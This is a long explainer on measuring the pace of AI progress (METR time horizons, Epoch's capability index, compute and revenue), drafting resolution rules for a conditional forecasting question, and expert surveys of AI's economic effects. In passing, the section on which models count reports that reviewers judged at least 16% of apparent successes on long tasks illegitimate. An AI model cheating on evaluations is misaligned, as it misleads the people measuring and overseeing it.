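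Human completion times are harder to establish for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in those times matter. METR treats each task's length as exact, although the length may be an estimate or come from only a few attempts, and METR leaves out the people who failed. Allowing for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

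This follows from the logarithm. If every human time is too long by a factor k, every horizon is too long by the same factor, so log h rises by log k for every model and the slope of the line stays the same. The slope changes only if k varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that it might, because stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the longest tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Nobody outside METR has the data to test this. A forecaster can therefore rely more on a condition about the doubling time than on one about reaching a particular number of hours, since an error by a constant factor affects only the second.

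A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. The horizon could jump with little improvement in the systems if difficulty levels off again beyond that point, or stall while they improve at the same pace if difficulty rises steeply.

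### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that results on these tasks badly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of task their models can complete with 80% success inside the companies. Naam found that METR's trend implies horizons for the same models that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, 2026, the trend implied 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

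Progress could stay exponential even if the time horizon on real work trailed the benchmark horizon by a fixed factor. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's 131-day rate, the real-work horizon would reach any given length 22 months after the benchmark horizon and keep doubling at the same pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Four months is a short time to judge that by, since it covers roughly one doubling at the 131-day rate.

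In an addendum, Naam considers three objections. The first is that the 26.7 hours is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement, so an error in the conversion would show up as part of the gap. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam used. The third is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80% success. If a quarter of the tasks people give a model were impossible, no model could succeed on more than 75% of them, and there would be no 80% horizon to report. METR, by contrast, had people complete every task in its original set at least once.

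The 80% figures are also the least certain part of METR's results. METR (2026) acknowledged that they are not fully independent of the 50% figures, because its two-parameter curve doesn't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. Better results on tasks that a system usually fails can therefore lower its 80% horizon. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes. The analysis that compared four growth curves put it at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but at 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied with a model that gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Because the estimates vary this much by method, some of Naam's 33-fold gap could come from the choice of statistical method.

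Still, METR's evidence supports Naam's claim that messy work is harder for AI. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as novelty or limited resources. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task had 3.2 features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. But success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. For tasks under an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that the lag stayed roughly constant, at least in that period and over a limited range of messiness, so there is much better evidence that the gap is large than that it is growing.

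### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark, as a fraction of the maximum, is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

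Only the difference C − D matters, so Epoch can add the same constant to every capability and difficulty without changing a prediction. This means the scale has no natural zero. Lewis notes that GPT-5 first scored 2.7 and later 150, because Epoch had changed the scale. Doubling has no meaning on such a scale, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Steady progress on the ECI means gaining the same number of points each year, which is a straight line on an ordinary chart.

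Something does double underneath. Rearranging the formula gives

score / (1 − score) = exp(α(C − D)),

so each point of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If C rises steadily, the score on a given benchmark might go from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% at equal intervals, with the odds doubling each time. The percentage itself cannot keep doubling, since it can't exceed 100.

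The time horizon has a similar structure. Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles with each gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks it completes. The steady line of the ECI and the steep curve of the time horizon are therefore nearly the same trend plotted on different axes. Lewis doubts that either axis measures capability itself. The horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, so if minutes were the right unit, one version update would have added more capability than the entire earlier history of AI. Lewis suggests that the time people need may rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them, which would partly explain the exponential on METR's chart.

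The ECI can also leave its trend by rising faster than the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined an internal version of the index. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports its finding that Anthropic's capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is right, progress at Anthropic has left its old straight line, but people who bet on continued progress wouldn't expect to lose because progress sped up. A condition therefore has to specify whether the pace must only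 stay above a minimum or must stay between a minimum and a maximum.

### Compute and revenue

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has a true zero and an exact unit, so a claim that it doubles has a plain meaning. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. But compute is an input. Cotra describes capability as depending on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities grow exponentially, their product does too, and the rates add:

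1/d = 1/d(compute) + 1/d(algorithms).

For example, if compute doubles every 12 months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every six, effective compute doubles every four. If compute then stops growing, effective compute still doubles every six months. A condition based on compute growth would no longer be met, even though progress had only slowed.

Counting operations would also miss an acceleration caused by better algorithms. Cotra reasons that if software progress makes capability advance twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In the illustration, the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency would have to fall from six months to 2.4 months.

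Revenue also has a true zero, and companies have reasons to count it carefully. It measures adoption: how many customers pay, how much they use and at what price. If a company halves its prices and customers respond by doubling their use, its revenue stays the same. Revenue can also double without any improvement in the models, as firms find uses for systems they already have. Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad unit for capability, but an example from the same essay shows how earnings can exaggerate differences in ability. The greatest footballers don't run or kick ten times better than an ordinary professional, but they earn many times more because the winners take most of the prizes. A small lead in capability could likewise bring an AI company a large share of the market.

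"AI progress stays exponential" can therefore mean several different conditions, and by the end of 2028 some could be true and others false. Training compute might level off while better algorithms keep the time horizon doubling, or customers might keep doubling their spending after the time horizon stops growing. Ruth would need a separate forecast of economic growth for each condition. If X is about revenue, AI stays on trend only in futures where firms are already paying for it on a large scale, which is a reason to put the chance of high growth above 44%. If X is about self-contained software tasks, the futures where AI stays on trend include some where it completes month-long programming projects but most offices have barely changed.

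## How to write the condition and its resolution rules

Resolution rules specify how, when and from which source a question's organizer decides the answer. Ruth's condition has none yet. If the condition is only that AI stays on its exponential trend to the end of 2028, two honest people could look at the same chart in 2029 and disagree about whether it was met, and anyone holding a called-off bet on growth wouldn't know whether to expect a refund. Choosing METR's time horizon as the measure solves only part of the problem, because the condition must also specify a doubling time.

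### How much depends on the rate

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(24/d) from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. The table below uses a hypothetical starting horizon of 30 hours and a month of 167 working hours.

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Horizon at the end of 2028 | As working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4-fold | 120 hours | 3 weeks |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 323 hours | 2 months |
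| 4.3 months | 48-fold | 1,436 hours | 9 months |
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 3,048 hours | 18 months |
| 2.9 months | 310-fold | 9,299 hours | 4.6 years |

METR's own estimates of the doubling time range from about 6.5 months down to 2.9, depending on the starting year, so the lower rows are plausible. The choice of doubling time matters even over a single year. Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours because it allowed for a faster recent pace, while the long-run pace alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours.

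People also get the arithmetic wrong. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a trader calculated that a three-month doubling time would require a horizon of about 43 hours by late November, then corrected the figure to 85. A question should therefore include its formula and the time horizons it implies.

### Four forms of the condition

The simplest condition is that a measure reaches a given level by a given date. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* offers six ranges, from under 6 hours to 24 hours or more, and translates their boundaries into doubling times since GPT-5, such as about 7 months for 8 hours and about 3.7 months for 24 hours. The answer is quick to check, but it depends on a single measurement. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval on that measurement runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which overlaps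 all six ranges. METR first estimated that model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours and later at about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The later estimate was 719 minutes, one minute under 12 hours, so the revision moved the model down a range.

A fitted growth rate uses more of the data. The Manifold market on the 2026 doubling time takes the models that set a record on release in the 12 months up to the latest record, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons. Suppose nine record-setting models appear at equal intervals over 24 months and the true doubling time is 5 months, but the first model's horizon is measured at half its true value. Comparing only the first and last models gives a doubling time of 4.1 months, while the fitted line gives 4.5. A growth rate is also less sensitive to errors that affect every model alike.

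A trend fitted only to record-setting models cannot show that progress has stopped. One participant in the Manifold discussion pointed out that if METR never published another measurement, the answer would be based on the seven record-setters up to Opus 4.6 and remain 3.7 months. It would also stay the same if METR kept measuring but no model beat the record again.

In a third form, the condition holds if the measure stays inside a band around a projected trend. This is the only one of the four forms that automatically separates "slower" from "faster", but the question writer has to decide where the projection starts and how wide the band is. Traders on Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* argued over whether to start from the trend line or from the best existing model, a version of Claude that was already above the line. Starting from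 the line would have counted that model's lead toward the next doubling. To see how width matters, suppose the projection for the end of 2028 is 1,436 hours and the band allows a factor of two either way. That band covers doubling times between 3.6 and 5.2 months, but its top is only four times its bottom, whereas the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the bottom. With measurements that noisy, nobody could be confident that a model was inside the band.

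The last form leaves the verdict to judges. This is especially useful for questions that run beyond a few years, because judges can cope with a test that breaks or a measure that nobody has invented yet. Manifold's *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* depends on what a "reasonable and well-informed observer" would conclude, and the creator decides borderline cases. Some of its criteria are precise. Doubling times must shrink fairly smoothly for at least five years, and an exponential curve fitted to the early part of the period must underpredict the later part. But the creator names no measure, accepts any five-year interval that ends before 2040, and requires that AI systems themselves drive most of the progress. Someone who can choose both the measure and the interval has many chances to find acceleration. The market showed a 48% chance with a single trader, so its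 price is almost no evidence of what people in general expect.

Manifold's *AI Progress Trajectory from 2028 to 2033* is closer to Ruth's condition. It had seven traders and prices of 33% for exponential progress, 24% for "hyperexponential", 12% for linear and 32% for "other". The creator lists AI companies' revenues and valuations, the state of the economy, and several benchmarks as the main factors, but doesn't say which prevails if they conflict, as the discussion of compute and revenue showed they easily could.

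Forecasters can interpret even a carefully defined condition differently. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight people with AI forecasting or research experience and ten superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. One condition was a threefold acceleration, meaning that over some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018. To compare models built with different algorithms, the researchers imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. The experts in the survey generally took the condition to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split, so some of the gap between the two groups' conditional forecasts came from picturing different futures.

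### A draft of the parent question

The draft below, written for the running example, uses a fitted rate with an upper and a lower limit, and keeps judges in reserve.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | How fast did the time horizon of public AI models on METR's software tasks grow from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028? |
| Measure and version | METR's 50% time horizon. All values must come from one version of METR's test, the newest that covers the whole period. |
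| Source | METR's published data as they stand on March 31, 2029. |
| Starting value | The highest horizon of any model released to the public by December 31, 2026. |
| Models | The starting model, and each later model that set a new record on public release by December 31, 2028. Runs that METR judges to be cheating count as failures. |
| Calculation | Fit a straight line by least squares to the base-2 logarithm of the horizon against release date. The doubling time is 1 divided by the slope. |
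| Thresholds | "On trend" means a doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months. "Faster" means less than 3.6 months. "Slower" means more than 7 months, or a record that fails to double during 2028, whatever the line shows. |
| Confidence intervals | Only METR's central estimates count. |
| Fallback | If METR stops publishing, changes its test so that no version covers the period, or gives only a minimum for a model and a higher value could change the answer, the judges choose among the three answers on the best public evidence. |
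| Not applicable | The question resolves this way only if at least two judges find the evidence too weak to choose. |
| Disputes | Three people named in advance, who may not trade on the question, decide by majority and publish their reasons by May 31, 2029. |

The question is limited to software tasks because the same two years of progress could fall into a different branch on another measure. Naam found much shorter horizons, and slower recent growth, for real work inside OpenAI than METR's trend implies. The question is also limited to "public AI models" for the same reason.

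Mixing versions of the test can create apparent growth. METR's January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which is 0.63 of a doubling. If a similar revision affected only the end of the period, comparing the first and last values would make a true doubling time of 8 months look like 6.6, and the result would be classed as "on trend" instead of "slower". If no version covers the whole period, the judges in the draft would have to join old estimates to new ones, as METR (2026) did for its long-run trend.

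The source clause specifies a day because published figures can change. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the earlier number because its rules required only that a major news source publish one, and traders who had bet on the correct figure lost. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so a question that resolved on the first published number would have kept the mistake.

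A fixed reading date is not enough if someone tampers with the source. Polymarket once relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War to settle whether Russian forces had captured the town of Myrnohrad. Hours before the deadline, the map changed to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the market to Yes, and the institute later called the edit unapproved and dismissed a staff member. The three months between the last eligible release and the reading date give METR time to notice an error in all but the last measurements. The draft would be safer if the judges could disregard a figure that METR withdraws before the judges publish their reasons.

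Those three months also give METR time to catch up on evaluations. Each one takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some releases and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. At one point in 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. The market on the best time horizon by August 2026 allows two months for late results.

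The Manifold doubling-time market has stricter rules than the draft about which models count. An AI system may use tools, but completing a task may not cost more than paying a person to do it. The rules also forbid running the system many times and keeping the answer that an automatic grader scores highest, since human engineers have no such grader. The draft relies on METR's standard procedure to rule out such advantages, which is simpler but gives METR more power over how the question resolves. The draft does mention cheating, because it is a large problem on long tasks. According to the Metavert account of METR's May 2026 risk report, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

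The thresholds are a judgment call. Seven months is roughly METR's long-run doubling time, and 3.6 months is midway between its estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so "faster" means close to the fastest pace METR has reported. Someone who thinks that pace is the true trend would set the thresholds lower.

Resolving the condition on the central estimate lets forecasters allow for measurement noise in their probabilities. That noise is large. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the whole confidence interval had to lie above a threshold, most questions would resolve to No because the test was noisy, regardless of AI's actual progress. Opus 4.6, with a central estimate of 12 hours, would not have met even a six-hour threshold.

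### Who decides

Words that seem clear when a question is written often turn out to be ambiguous when it has to be resolved. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He then appeared in a jacket that some news organizations eventually called a suit, and Polymarket's voters changed sides several times before settling on No. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but Polymarket did not count this as an invasion because its rules required an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory. As Astral Codex Ten argues, both were cases of honest ambiguity. The draft uses "exponential" and "slowdown" only as labels for ranges of months, because relying on the words themselves would cause the same arguments.

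On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the rules. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their stake to the winners. Voters therefore gain by voting with the majority, which usually means voting for the truth. This system went wrong in a market on a US–Ukraine mineral deal. Traders who held Yes contracts pressed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. With two minutes left, an employee recommended No, then switched to Yes after seeing that Yes was already winning. Yes won with 99% of the vote.

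The draft instead names three judges, bars them from trading and gives them two months to decide. There are precedents on Manifold. The doubling-time market names Eli Lifland as the final judge, and the creator of a question about Manifold users' expectations for sudden jumps in long-task ability promised not to bet on it. In September 2025, about a year after writing the question, that creator had to explain that a range of 15 to 60 minutes would count as 30 minutes, and 1 to 4 hours as 2 hours. This came too late for anyone who had already bet on a different reading. Three judges can make mistakes too, but traders can at least look up the judges' past opinions before betting.

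### The child question

A full wording of Ruth's outcome would be:

*Supposing that the parent question resolves "on trend", will US real GDP in the fourth quarter of 2030 be more than 6.09% higher than in the fourth quarter of 2028? Both figures come from the latest release that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has published by April 30, 2031, without rounding the result. If the bureau no longer publishes the series, the judges use its official replacement, and if there is none, the question is not applicable. The judges of the parent question settle disputes by June 30, 2031. If the parent question resolves any other way, forecasts on this question do not count.*

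The 6.09% is 1.03² − 1, the total growth from two years at 3%. Using a total avoids having to choose between two kinds of average. If the economy grew 6.05% in one year and not at all in the next, the simple average would be 3.03%, but the steady yearly rate giving the same total would be 2.98%. The starting and ending figures come from the same release because the bureau revises old figures when it publishes new ones, and comparing figures from different releases could count a revision as growth.

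Measuring GDP growth from one fourth quarter to the next captures only the growth within that year. The usual annual rate compares the average level of GDP in one year with the average in the year before, so it also picks up growth from the earlier year. Suppose GDP rose 1% from each quarter to the next during 2028 and then stayed flat through 2029. The average for 2029 would still be 1.5% above the average for 2028, but growth from the fourth quarter of 2028 to the fourth quarter of 2029 would be zero.

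The condition should also close before the outcome period begins so that the outcome can't help cause the condition. If the parent question ran to the end of 2030, a boom in 2029 could pay for the data centers that kept AI on trend in 2030. Judges who already knew the growth figures might also let them influence a close decision. The draft counts AI progress only through December 31, 2028, and uses METR's data as they stand about a month before the first official estimate of 2029 growth would normally appear.

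Giving the condition and the outcome separate dates doesn't help if the outcome is part of the condition. The Manifold trajectory market's creator writes that linear progress would leave GDP growth at around 3%, and that exponential progress would have some real effect on it. Ruth could not use that market as her parent question, because high growth would be evidence that the condition had been met. Suppose judges therefore refused to call AI progress exponential in half of the on-trend futures with low growth. Her table gives those futures a probability of 0.28, so 0.14 would still meet the condition, and her conditional forecast would rise from 44% to 0.22 / 0.36, or 61%, even though nothing about AI or the economy had changed. A revenue condition has a milder version of this problem, because AI companies' sales are part of the economic activity that GDP measures.

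### Slower, faster and not applicable

Ruth's 16% chance of high growth if AI leaves the trend is an average over two very different situations, slower and faster progress. Suppose she gives "slower" a probability of 0.44 with a 10% chance of high growth, and "faster" a probability of 0.06 with a 60% chance. The probability that AI leaves the trend and growth is high is then 0.044 + 0.036 = 0.08, as in her original table, and dividing by 0.50 gives 16%. Someone who used 16% to prepare for a slowdown would overestimate the chance of high growth, and someone who used it to prepare for an acceleration would greatly underestimate it. Metaculus users would need a separate conditional pair for each of the three answers.

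A catch-all branch can be just as misleading. In the Manifold trajectory market, "other" covers a burst bubble, a deliberate pause and AI takeover, and a trader asked whether it also covered S-shaped growth. "Other" was nearly the most likely answer, at 32%, but a growth forecast conditional on it would be useless. The draft avoids this problem because every possible doubling time falls in one of its three ranges.

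If nobody can tell whether AI stayed on the trend, the question needs to resolve as "not applicable" rather than "No", which would mean that AI left the trend. An informal poll of METR staff, quoted in the comments on the Manifold market for August 2026, shows how much the distinction can matter. Twelve people gave an average chance of 68% that the best horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, supposing METR still reported a comparable figure. On average, they gave only about a 60% chance that such a figure would exist. If a missing figure counted as "No", the probability of "Yes" would fall to 0.60 × 0.68, or 41%, and readers would mistake doubts about the test for doubts about AI progress.

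Platforms make this distinction. In the Metaculus question *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024), options appear as "annulled" and not as "No". Annulments can still bias the results, because METR is most likely to lose its measure when models outgrow the tasks, so annulled questions would come disproportionately from futures with fast progress. Suppose the question failed in 10% of Ruth's slower futures, 30% of those on trend and 80% of the faster ones. Faster futures would then make up 1.6% of the resolved questions instead of 6%. This is why the draft asks the judges to rule on a broken test first and allows "not applicable" only if they cannot decide.

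### Hard cases

A saturated benchmark, one on which models already solve most of the tasks, is no longer hypothetical. In February, a progress report from METR (2026) described the test as nearly saturated, weeks after METR had expanded it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still concluded that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic, the developer. Under the draft, a minimum can settle the question only if no higher value would change the answer. Otherwise the judges do roughly what METR did in June, but using only public evidence. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November make saturation less likely soon, but at METR's doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows 48-fold in two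 years.

A company might also keep its strongest model to itself. According to Metavert, METR estimated in its May report that the public frontier was at about 12 hours and judged that companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. If the lag between internal and public models stays the same, it delays the public trend without changing its slope. But if companies held models back six months longer in 2028 than in 2026, the public would see 18 months of progress in 24, and a true doubling time of 5.5 months would look like 7.3. The draft would then resolve "slower" even though AI itself was on trend. That is defensible for Ruth's purposes, because most firms can use only public models. The same rule would be wrong for a question about how fast AI companies can automate their own research.

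If a law halted the training of stronger models in mid-2027, new records would soon stop and the draft would again resolve "slower". That is correct if X is about what happens, whatever the cause. Giving a pause its own branch would hardly change Ruth's 44%, since AI would rarely stay on trend through a long pause. It would matter for her forecast in the slower branch, because a legal halt and a technical dead end might affect investment quite differently. Anyone interested in the limits of the technology should make a pause a separate branch.

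The draft handles a burst followed by a plateau worst. Suppose the horizon doubles at an even pace five times in 2027, from 30 hours to 960, and no model improves on that in 2028. By level alone, progress is on trend, because 960 hours is within the range of 323 to 3,048. A line through the record-setters gives a doubling time of 2.4 months, which makes the answer "faster". The draft's extra clause, which requires the record to double during 2028, makes the answer "slower". That clause matches what people mean by progress staying exponential. An economist might still prefer the level, because firms would enter 2029 with AI as capable as steady progress could have made it, and would have had a year to learn how to use it.

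### Real questions about the pace of AI

Most public questions about the pace of AI ask forecasters to predict the pace itself, and few use it as a condition. The busiest is the Manifold market on the 2026 doubling time, which had 63 traders. At one point in 2026, it gave a probability of about 70% that the doubling time would be under 4.5 months. The market is useful for estimating P(X) but doesn't cover growth or employment.

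Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copies the answer to a Metaculus question, which resolves Yes if the odds of human-level AI in Metaculus forecasts triple within two months. Odds are p / (1 − p), so a rise from 60% to 81.8% would qualify. This makes resolution easy, but it measures forecasters' surprise rather than AI progress itself. It would miss a rapid advance that forecasters had expected, and it might resolve Yes because a persuasive essay changed their minds.

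Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) showed that a platform can produce many conditional questions, with one new pair a week and about 60 planned over 14 months. The Metaculus question about world GDP after human-level AI is also conditional, but its condition is about whether AI reaches a milestone, not how quickly it improves. METR's pilot survey comes closest to the draft, because its condition was an acceleration of AI progress and it asked about energy use and catastrophes as outcomes. But its 18 participants gave their forecasts in a survey, so nobody could trade against an answer that looked wrong.

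## What experts forecast under scenarios of AI progress

Karger and colleagues asked 560 people, many more than in METR's pilot, to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The economist Tyler Cowen expected the survey's results to remain the best available estimates for some time (*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, Marginal Revolution, 2026). Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030 but doesn't specify a growth rate.

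### Three descriptions of 2030

The full descriptions run to several paragraphs each. These are some of the main differences:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
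| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do it in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |
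| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis can also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

An ability counts if some AI system has it with roughly a professional's reliability and costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time. It counts even if nobody uses the system, for example because regulation or slow integration keeps it out of workplaces. Forecasters therefore predict adoption instead of assuming it, which avoids the problem with conditions based on revenue.

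Participants imagined a panel of AI researchers, economists and policy experts deciding at the end of 2030 which scenario best matched actual progress. They gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This method produces an answer even if software fits one scenario and robots fit another.

Exponential progress on METR's measure would probably mean rapid progress in software. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours early in 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months from then on, it would reach about 3,700 hours by the end of 2030, or 22 months of full-time work, compared with five days in the moderate scenario. The survey's forecasts under the rapid scenario are the closest it has to forecasts conditional on exponential progress. But that scenario also requires robot plumbers and prize-winning novels, and a trend in software tasks is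 weak evidence about either.

### Economists and AI experts

Of the 52 people whom Karger and colleagues call AI experts, 27 worked in the AI industry and 25 on AI policy. The average probabilities, in percent, hardly differ between them and the economists:

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
| AI experts | 52 | 38.1 | 45.9 | 16.1 |
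| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 12.6 |
| US public | 401 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

Forecasts varied widely around the average within each group. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least a 60% chance.

The next table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. The wealth share is the percentage of national wealth held by the richest tenth of households, which was 71.2% in 2023. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th-percentile to the median 90th-percentile forecast. Respondents were asked for these percentiles only for the rapid scenario and overall.

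| Outcome in 2050 (%) | Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Economists | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) | 2.5 (0.4–5.0) |
| | AI experts | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) | 3.0 (1.2–5.3) |
| Participation | Economists | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 (45.5–61.0) | 58.3 (50.0–65.0) |
| | AI experts | 59.7 | 59.0 | 54.0 (45.7–61.3) | 59.7 (53.7–65.0) |
| Wealth share | Economists | 73.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 (69.9–85.2) | 75.0 (69.0–80.2) |
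| | AI experts | 74.0 | 77.0 | 80.1 (70.0–90.0) | 75.0 (67.9–82.1) |

The two groups therefore differ mainly about growth, especially in the rapid scenario. Superforecasters were closer to the economists on growth, forecasting 4.0% in that scenario, but they expected faster AI progress to raise the wealth share by less, from 72.2% in the slow scenario to 75.0% in the rapid one.

Karger and colleagues calculate that a difference of one percentage point in annual growth would make the US economy a quarter larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion on the economists' rapid path compared with $43.7 trillion on their overall path. Still, the rapid path's 3.5% growth is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. Others mentioned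 an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers.

The forecast fall in participation, from 62% in February 2026 to 55%, is more unusual. The economists expected 2.8 points of that seven-point fall even with slow AI progress. The remaining 4.2 points represent about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that the gap between scenarios does not isolate AI's effect.

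The median of 55% also combines two quite different views of rapid progress. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 in that scenario gave a median forecast of 46.6% for participation in 2050, compared with 58.0% among the others. Those who expected AI to transform production also tended to expect it to replace workers, so few of them expected high growth together with the median participation rate.

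Some forecasts outside the survey are far higher. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, modeled an "extreme" scenario in which GDP growth rises to 15% a year by 2030. The economists' median for 2025–2029 under rapid progress was 3.3%. Much of this gap arises because the extreme scenario has AI performing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, whereas the rapid scenario requires only that AI be able to do such work. An economist who expects firms to take 20 years to adopt AI could accept both figures. The difference in periods also matters, because a late surge raises growth in 2030 much more than it raises a five-year average.

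Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) gives the view of a superforecaster who took part and disagreed strongly with the rest. In a related survey in February 2026, the forecaster gave rapid progress a 49% chance and predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The forecaster objects that the conditions stop at 2030, so someone who expects machines to replace most human labor during the 2030s anyway will see little difference between the scenarios by 2050. The forecaster also argues that capability and adoption can't be separated that far ahead, because very capable AI could run new companies that displace the slow adopters. If so, the historical lags that economists cited are a poor guide to the rapid scenario.

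Bayesian Investor also suspects that the AI company employees who expected the least from AI were the most willing to spend hours on a survey. This is possible because only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted (3%) finished. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which changed little, but did not adjust the AI experts' results. Only two of the economists came from the sample of especially well-known ones, such as Nobel laureates.

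### Do the forecasts add up?

The economists' average scenario probabilities and median growth forecasts for 2050 give

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6,

close to their overall forecast of 2.5%. The same calculation gives 75.0% for the wealth share, which matches exactly, and 57.6% for participation, compared with an overall forecast of 58.3%. For the AI experts' growth forecasts the fit is looser. Their branches imply 3.7%, but their overall median is 3.0%.

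This doesn't prove that the AI experts were inconsistent, since group medians need not add up even when each person's forecasts do. Suppose three forecasters each give two scenarios a 50% chance:

| Forecaster | Growth if slow | Growth if fast | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Median | 2 | 5 | 3 |

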